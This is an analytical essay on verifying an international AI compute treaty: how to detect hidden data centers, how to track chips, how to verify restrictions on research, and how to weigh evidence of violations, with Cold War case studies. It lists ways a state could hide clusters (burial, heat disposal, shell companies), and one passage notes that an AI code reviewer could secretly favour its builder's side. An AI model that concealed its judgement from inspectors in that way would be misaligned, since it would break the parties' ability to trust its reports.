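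Even with a divided key, designers must also decide what a chip does when it receives no instructions. If it stops, anyone who cuts the connection can shut down the data center without holding any part of the key. If it keeps running, an operator can continue a forbidden run by blocking the stop order. Rivals would probably accept only chips that keep running, so the switch would be least reliable against the operators it was meant to stop.

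## Finding undeclared data centers and research

Inspectors at a declared data center have an address, an inventory and an operator who must answer their questions. To confirm that a country has no undeclared data centers, they would have to search all of it without the operators' help, and they could never be certain they had looked everywhere.

A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a site that existed. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a hidden cluster of chips. If their methods would find such a cluster 90 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing reduces the probability to about 2 per cent. If the methods would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent. So governments need to know how large a site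 has to be before a search would probably find it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised data centers and training runs. A government can use five without the suspected country's cooperation: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three others require access to data centers, chip factories or AI developers, and two require chips that report their own location or use. For each method, the paper gives a precedent and a way to evade it. For example, a country could bury a data center, pump its heat into a lake, buy chips through shell companies, or keep the staff small so that there are fewer potential whistleblowers.

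In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask at what size each method stops working. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most widely used for AI.) The eight proposals they reviewed contain 15 types of measure for controlling monitored sites but only eight for finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations come to require fewer chips.

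### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual.

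A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also used at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | If nobody hides the site | If somebody does |
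|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but inspectors can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | Hard to tell from other buildings | Very hard to find |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign | Very hard to find |

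Detection gets much worse below 10,000 H100-equivalents, although 1,000 could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months. Some proposals also set much lower limits than the reference agreement might. One of the eight would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower than the size of the smallest site that satellites might reliably detect.

Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more computing with the same power. *Google Omaha*, a directory entry by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that this Nebraska data center holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies its computers with 237 megawatts. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, ten megawatts would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028. A search that finds only sites above ten megawatts would therefore miss more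 and more computing.

### How good is the ten-megawatt figure?

The figure comes from one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data center above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

That is very little evidence. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Even below that range, a program that recognised half of all small sites would miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

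The figure may also be too optimistic, because recognising a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country. In a country with a million industrial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give analysts a thousand false leads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It warns that analysts may be unable to find even sites this large without already knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too generic. A large data hall resembles a warehouse, and some of Amazon's designs may show no clear sign of cooling.

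Epoch AI, which finds data centers by combining satellite images with permits and company documents, has had similar difficulties even in the United States, where most owners aren't trying to hide their sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that some data centers would be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database. It also said that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

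Satellites are much better at tracking known sites than at finding unknown ones. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. An inspector could use the same method to check a declared construction schedule.

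Counting a site's cooling equipment also gives a rough estimate of its power capacity. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300. Such an estimate would reveal a site many times larger than its owner had declared, but an extra 10,000 chips would fall within the margin of error.

### Hiding the heat

A government could hide 10,000 chips in a factory that already has a large power supply and cooling plant, since cooling towers on a small building would attract attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because chips run and need cooling around the clock, but a factory that never closes might look much the same.

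A violator could also bury the data center, give it its own power supply, and disguise the digging as mining. Instruments can detect the vibrations of underground machinery, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be close by. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion about one mine, but they can't be used to search a whole country.

The sea seems an even better hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed, using 150 to 200 megawatts. They estimated how much it would warm the water with

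temperature rise = power / (c × current speed × width × depth),

where c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about four million joules. Suppose a 200-megawatt cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes through ten metres of water. A current of 0.17 metres per second would then keep the rise to about 0.3 degrees, which satellites could not distinguish from natural variation. In nearly still water, a 150-megawatt cluster would warm the surface by between 0.7 and 2.4 degrees, so a lake or sheltered bay would be a bad choice.

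Listening for the site isn't much easier. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating sensor would have to come within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, which usually means entering the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at these frequencies.

Repairs would be the operator's worst problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour, and technicians can't walk into a sealed pod to replace a cable. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other governments can track those ships. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a government would find it much easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where equipment and staff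 can come and go unnoticed.

Electricity records could expose some disguised buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws ten megawatts day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less after closing time. But somewhere between 335 and 1,325 known data centers also draw more than ten megawatts, and so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have counted 137 such mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or spies, to get the records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

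Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records, because a building that looks normal may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. This works against careless operators, but a cluster inside an aluminium smelter might evade both methods.

### Following the chips

A government can also count the chips that manufacturers have made and subtract the ones it can account for. Few other products are as easy to count where they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their smallest features.

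Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to unnamed owners in China and 3.4 million to other companies, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

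Epoch AI's search for buildings covered only large sites, and many of the unnamed owners are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI mentions small cloud companies, government-backed projects and scientific laboratories. These numbers therefore don't mean that owners have hidden 85 per cent of the world's AI chips.

The "traced" chips have also been matched to owners only by estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides total sales among buyers using information from company accounts, analysts and press reports. It doesn't track where each chip is, and it usually counts a chip when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be to a company that assembles servers. It also covers owners rather than users, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. The database can therefore show roughly how many chips Microsoft owns, but not which chips are in any particular building.

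Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000.

Trade records can reveal smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can also find much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts.

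If China signed the reference agreement and declared its smuggled chips, the United States could not tell from these estimates whether the list was complete. The gap between the low and high estimates equals about 130 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. China might also be reluctant to declare chips if that exposed the buyers and smugglers to American prosecution. The two governments would probably need to agree on an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

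Chip tracking could be much better after an agreement began. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and the chip could report its location. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could tamper with the chip or fake the satellite navigation signals it relies on, and that older chips would not have the feature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also checking the records of companies that sell other specialised data center equipment.

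If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think the concentrated supply chain makes such tracking technically feasible. However, they don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's domestic controls, and China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection. The smuggling figures also show how many chips escape controls today, although a future system could have the importing country's help.

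### People who know about a hidden site

Builders, technicians and researchers would know about a secret data center however well its owners disguised it. Suppose each person on the project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n.

The chance is 92 per cent for 500 people but 14 per cent for 30. Secret projects therefore have good reason to stay small. They would also recruit loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

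Rewards could encourage more people to report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. That programme offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under an AI agreement, the parties would have to fund the rewards in advance, because a secret government project is unlikely to pay a fine. Someone who exposes a Chinese military project would also need a safe place to live more than money. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum for whistleblowers and their families, though they would first have to get out of the country.

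A government may stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, which would let inspectors speak to them in person. Interviewing everybody also protects a source, because the employer can't identify who talked just by checking who met an inspector. Scher suggests that officials from the interviewee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but that would remove most of this protection.

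Inspectors could also work permanently inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident inspectors at an AI company could attend meetings, read experiment logs and notice when a team stopped discussing its work. But the company could show them its official projects and do the forbidden ones elsewhere, and an inspector from a rival country could be a spy, as some weapons inspectors in Iraq were.

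Even so, resident evaluators might notice gaps left by a secret project. If ten senior researchers left within a month for jobs they would not describe, an evaluator could ask where they had gone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that their work had become secret. The IAEA studies scientific publications for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

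### An inspection right nobody has used

A government that suspects a particular building will want it inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. Scher proposes a similar right for AI but notes that no member of the convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

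Perhaps nobody has cheated in a way that called for such an inspection, or perhaps the threat of one has been enough. Governments also have good reasons not to demand one. A demand is a public accusation, and making it may force the accuser to reveal something about its sources. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish. The accused government can also respond by demanding an inspection of its own. A similar right in an AI agreement might therefore go unused even when one side had real suspicions.

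Under the convention, the host can take up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That's enough time to erase records or drive away a container with 100 chips. Removing 10,000 chips and their cooling plant in that time would be much harder, especially if the site were monitored by satellite.

Routine inspections have a better record. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and neither country had to accuse the other of anything to carry one out. An AI agreement could likewise give each side a fixed number of visits to buildings of its choice, so that using one would not cause a diplomatic incident. But if one of 300 suspicious buildings hid a cluster, 18 random visits would have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it, so inspectors would still depend on whistleblowers, satellites and spies to shorten the list.

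### Research that needs only one server

Some proposals go further than the reference agreement and also restrict research, so that better algorithms can't undermine a limit on compute. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could verify such a restriction but leaves open which research it should cover.

Some of this research needs very little hardware. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the algorithmic innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s fit into one server, which could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

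Undeclared research is harder to find than undeclared chips. Chips have serial numbers and come from factories, so inspectors can compare what they find with what manufacturers made, but nobody has a similar inventory of ideas. A researcher can work out a new training method on paper, and an experiment to make a model safer may look almost identical to one that makes it more capable.

However, the finding about innovations doesn't mean that half of AI progress could continue on one server, because it counts innovations without weighing their importance, and the other half needed more compute. Researchers also report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team with eight chips could produce plenty of promising ideas but would have trouble telling which would improve a frontier model.

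Scher would use this weakness to catch the team. If it tried its best idea on a large, monitored cluster, inspectors could review the training code there for undeclared methods. This would fail if the country also had a large hidden cluster, which he considers the hardest problem for the whole system.

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, 12 apply to declared organisations and five to declared chips. The other three are meant to prevent the development or spread of AI models and methods that would help with forbidden research. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects. Some of the cheaper measures would do little against a determined cheat. For instance, five or more employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that their company is doing no forbidden research, but a government running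 a secret programme could easily find five people to sign.

The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher's estimates range from a few thousand to tens of millions, depending on who is included, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable. About 40 full-time interviewers could interview 30,000 researchers for two hours each every year. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they can't be persuaded to defect as people can. Once AI can do most of the work, a secret project will need chips but hardly any researchers, and the methods that depend on people will lose much of their value.

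### Letting an AI read the code

Inspectors could not read all the code at a large AI company, and the company would not want them to. Scher therefore suggests having an AI system screen the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings about compliance. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without showing anyone the algorithm.

This resembles the information barrier for nuclear warheads, but the judgement is much harder because the reviewing AI has to understand what a piece of research is for, while a warhead detector measures a few physical properties. Researchers could disguise their code to fool the AI, and a reviewer built by one side might secretly favour that side. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the AI sees all the code, including code on undeclared machines.

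False alarms would reveal some secrets. If a company made 10,000 code changes a day and the AI wrongly flagged one in a thousand, human inspectors would have to look at ten innocent changes every day. Even a correct report reveals that the company has found a new method. Code review is still one of the better options for declared companies, because most of their work would stay private and inspectors could concentrate on a small part of it.

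Other measures would reach much further into people's lives. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where phones are banned, sting operations, and official review of papers before publication. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist who criticized it could classify her as a high-risk researcher, then search her computer in the name of the treaty. Scher suggests that an international judge approve searches, but the judge would need the host government's consent to take office.

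Democracies have had trouble keeping scientific ideas secret too. American law automatically classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other people published similar information. AI research is much more widely known than bomb design was, and many more people do it.

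One way to find forbidden research is to screen everything users ask AI models to do. This would probably affect more people than any other measure. AI companies already screen for some prohibited uses, but here the results would be used to enforce a treaty, and the system would cover hundreds of millions of people to find a few thousand researchers. It would also miss a team running its own model on a hidden server. That seems like little benefit for so much surveillance, especially compared with a whistleblower programme, which requires no spying on ordinary users.

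The reference agreement avoids these measures by not restricting research. But as algorithms improve, the threshold will have to fall to cover smaller clusters, which inspectors are least likely to find.

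## From a suspicious sign to a finding of violation

Suppose a Chinese data center's monthly accounts leave eight million chip-hours unexplained. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours, so the chips could have trained a secret model. They could also have been idle and a faulty program failed to record that, or a customer could have lied about its work. American officials have to find out which happened before they can fairly say that China broke the agreement.

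### Anomalies, breaches and violations

The missing hours are an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what a party has declared. A procedural breach is a failure to do something the agreement requires for verification, such as delivering records on time or admitting inspectors. An operator that refuses to hand over its logs commits a procedural breach even if the chips were idle. A substantive violation is an act the agreement forbids, such as an undeclared run above the threshold.

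Even if a run is proven, the government may not be responsible for it. Suppose a customer rented 10,000 chips through 20 false accounts, and the cloud company mistook the work for 20 small jobs. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers call this link attribution. If the customer acted alone, China is not responsible for the run.

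China could still be in breach if it had promised to prevent such runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to forbidden research. Its draft treaty, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, requires each government to refrain from such research and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing it. An accuser would therefore not have to prove that anyone in Beijing gave an order. But the rule treats a government that a company deceived the same as one that planned the run. It would be fairer to also consider what the government does once it learns of the run, particularly whether it stops the work and hands over the logs.

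### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 5 per cent of data centers like this one are hiding a violation. A monitor raises an alarm at 90 per cent of the violators and, wrongly, at 10 per cent of the honest sites. Among 1,000 such data centers, it would flag 45 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 honest sites. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so the probability of a violation after an alarm is

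(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent.

The monitor is fairly accurate, but honest sites are so much more common that most of the alarms come from them.

A second source helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning whatever misleads the monitor does not also mislead the source. The probability rises to 81 per cent if a whistleblower programme with the same error rates also points to the site, and falls back to 5 per cent if the programme finds nothing.

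Suppose instead that the second source is another power sensor, and that the same software update causes false alarms in both. When the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second also gives one 80 per cent of the time. Two alarms then raise the probability to only 35 per cent, barely higher than after one alarm.

| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with a shared weakness |
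|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent | 45 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 32 per cent | 81 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 79 per cent | 97 per cent | 81 per cent |

The table also shows why governments can share all their evidence, reason correctly and still disagree. An American official who initially put the chance of a violation at 30 per cent would find one alarm fairly convincing, while a Brazilian diplomat who started at 1 per cent would think it was probably a mistake.

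The United States faced the problem of shared weaknesses in the 1980s. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely" violation, according to the fact sheet in the Reagan Library (1984). Every estimate of the tests' size depended on how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves, so a mistake about the rock would affect them all. The rock carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada did, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

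The two governments had foreseen some of this difficulty and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement could include a similar allowance, since a developer can't predict exactly how many FLOP a run will take.

### What to do while the evidence is unclear

A 32 per cent chance doesn't prove anything, but it is too high to ignore. An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five increasingly severe ways to act on evidence like this. The mildest is to ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides.

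If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, inspectors can investigate the suspicious site more thoroughly than would be practical at every site, for instance by rerunning more of its declared training. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 30 random checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance. The IAEA does something similar when it remeasures a nuclear plant's entire stock of material. Such investigations are slow and expensive for everyone, which also gives operators a reason to keep careful records.

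The inspectors could then ask for more intrusive access. An automated test that normally reports only a pass or a fail could release more detail. The company's own employees could also start reading the records, and eventually the rival's inspectors might read the company's code. The paper warns that even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. If 32 per cent of suspected companies were guilty, about two in three of those that gave up secrets this way would be innocent.

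In an emergency, the inspecting side could demand that some or all of the accused country's declared clusters shut down during the investigation. At $2 an hour per H100, a rental price the paper uses elsewhere, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day. That's affordable for a week at one site, but not across a whole country every time a sensor malfunctions. A shutdown of declared clusters also would not stop chips in undeclared buildings.

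The most severe option is to impose part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability, without waiting for proof. This is meant to deter a government from committing many small violations and keeping each one ambiguous. If ten independent alarms each have a 32 per cent chance of being real, there is only a 2 per cent chance that all ten are false. But most of the penalties would still be for conduct that broke no rule, and an honest government penalized a few times might well leave the agreement.

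### Thirty-six hours and five days

Article XI of the draft treaty sets deadlines for the first of these steps. A government with a concern notifies the accused government, the Director-General of the treaty's technical body, and the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't resolve the issue, the accuser can take it to the council, which may share what it knows, ask the technical body for more documents, or hold closed technical sessions. If the council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions and other measures.

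The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days for an explanation, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten for a similar clarification. They chose five because AI moves quickly, and they say even that may be too long. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would need 29 days for 10²⁵ FLOP, could finish a run just over the limit in about three days, before the explanation was due.

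The procedure has a more serious weakness at the next step, the challenge inspection. An accuser can request one, and once the council calls for it, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block a visit to a Chinese site. The inspected government must also approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives the host no such veto.

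The draft partly makes up for this at declared sites. If the technical body can't be confident that chips there are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Nobody has to prove a violation first. This sensibly avoids arguments over guilt, but it applies only to chips the inspectors know about.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

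The United States reached its own findings about Soviet violations in the 1980s. Its January 1984 report described some violations as certain and others as "almost certain", "probable" or "likely", without giving numerical probabilities for these terms. A government that judges its own complaint may be right, but other countries have reason to suspect that it chose its conclusion before examining the evidence.

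An international secretariat could take over part of the work by reporting, for example, that an undeclared run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP took place at a named site. Governments would then decide whether China was responsible. The secretariat's technical staff would be more credible on the number of FLOP than on what officials in Beijing knew. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China are also expected to assess compliance independently, so each would probably have reached a conclusion before the council met.

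The necessary standard of proof depends on what follows from a finding. Let F be the harm done by acting against an innocent party and M the harm done by overlooking a real violation. Acting on a probability P is worthwhile if P × M exceeds (1 − P) × F, which means if

P > F / (F + M).

An unwarranted inspection might do a ninth as much harm as an overlooked violation, so a 10 per cent probability of a violation would justify inspecting. If a wrongful public condemnation does as much harm as an overlooked violation, the probability must be above 50 per cent. A mistaken action that could start a war might do nine times as much harm as an overlooked violation, which raises the required probability to 90 per cent. In the earlier example, one alarm is enough for an inspection, and two independent alarms are enough for a condemnation but not for the most dangerous responses. The draft treaty lets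 a government take even those responses on "credible evidence", a phrase that Washington and Beijing could easily interpret very differently.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a victim may rely more heavily on indirect evidence when another state controls the evidence, as long as the indirect evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Mines had damaged two British warships in 1946 in Albanian waters, where Britain could not freely investigate. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A similar argument could apply to a government that must have known about a cluster drawing 100 megawatts from its national grid.

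### When the accused refuses access

A government that refuses an inspection has committed a procedural breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the parties could also presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites that the agency suspected of holding nuclear waste. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council without having to prove that there was hidden plutonium.

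A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when innocent governments rarely refuse. Suppose a violator would refuse 80 per cent of the time, and an innocent government with military secrets in the building 40 per cent of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of a violation from 32 per cent to only 49 per cent. If managed access protected those secrets well enough to cut the innocent government's refusal rate to 5 per cent, a refusal would raise the probability to 88 per cent. Better protection for secrets would therefore make refusals more incriminating. Saddam Hussein's refusals to open his palaces were weak evidence because he feared assassination, and managed access would have done little to ease that fear.

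The Corfu Channel judges also faced a refusal when Britain, citing secrecy, would not produce its naval orders. The court declined to draw any conclusion from this. If the parties to a treaty want refusals to count as evidence, they should therefore write that into the treaty.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge unfinished radar in Siberia. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared it with similar Soviet radars and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier.

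The dispute was over the building's purpose, not its existence, because the ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, but allowed radars for tracking objects in space anywhere. This radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. Its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of Soviet early-warning radars, whereas an older type of satellite-tracking radar used a combination of angles up to 80 degrees. The radar also filled a gap in the Soviet Union's early-warning coverage.

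The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building the radar in a meeting of the joint commission set up under the treaty. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis replied that it was in the wrong place and faced the wrong way to follow the launch or landing of Soviet crewed spacecraft. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) made the exchange public by reporting on a leaked secret document.

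In January 1984 the US government called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. A year later President Reagan dropped the qualification in a message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1985). In September 1987 three American congressmen spent four hours at the site and said the radar did not violate the treaty at that time (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*). They had found a shoddy building with no protection against a nuclear blast, which was fairly good evidence that the radar could not direct a missile defence in wartime. But the treaty also prohibited inland early-warning radars, and the State Department kept to its finding.

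Soviet officials already knew that the Americans were right. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. He added that the Americans were disputing the "numerous explanations" they had heard about space.

In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar but still denied that it was a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October, an ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face". The United States meanwhile refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone. In October 1989, more than six years after the satellite found the radar, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet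 parliament that it was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

Washington was right about the violation but may have been wrong to fear that the Soviet Union was preparing a missile defence for the whole country. Arms Control Wonk (2019) gives a more ordinary explanation, that Krasnoyarsk was much easier to build on than a legal site near Norilsk, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure. According to *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*, American intelligence agencies agreed that the large new Soviet radars could support a wide missile defence but disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would use them that way. Likewise, proving that a secret training run took place would not prove that its owner wanted to dominate the world.

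### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it made the accusation public without naming the missile. It privately gave Russia further details, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved. Russian officials replied that they could not tell which missile the Americans meant, and they accused the United States of violating the treaty too, such as by placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

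In late 2017 an American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that it existed but said its range was legal. A year later Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the evidence. Russia had fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had also fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

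NATO's members jointly declared in December 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty. The next month, Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launcher and canister and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its container. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019, more than six years after first raising the issue, and Russia never admitted a violation.

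Other governments could check the finding about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the building stayed in place. For the 9M729 missile, they largely had to trust American records of flights that had lasted minutes. A secret training run would be more like the missile case, because the chips can go back to serving customers afterwards, and the evidence would consist of logs, sensor readings and testimony.

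### The cost of showing the evidence

An accuser that discloses its evidence may win its case but lose the source that would have revealed the next violation. When the United States gave Russia the coordinates of missile tests, it also revealed which tests its sensors had observed. If the United States showed China a page from a secret laboratory's training log, Chinese investigators could list everyone who had seen it.

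Governments therefore try to limit who sees the evidence. The Reagan administration gave Congress classified and unclassified versions of its 1985 findings and left some issues out of the public version. In the North Korean case, the IAEA's board saw American satellite photographs in a closed session. Secrecy makes a finding less persuasive to people who haven't seen the evidence, but disclosure doesn't guarantee that the finding is right. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the Security Council as evidence of hidden weapons that inspectors never found.

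The draft treaty makes this problem worse by requiring its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The rule prevents either country from claiming that the body hid something. But if an American agency passed on a spy's report about a Chinese laboratory, the body would apparently have to show it to Beijing. The draft protects the names of whistleblowers, but a detailed report can reveal its source without a name. American agencies would probably keep their best evidence to themselves, and the council would have to judge without it.

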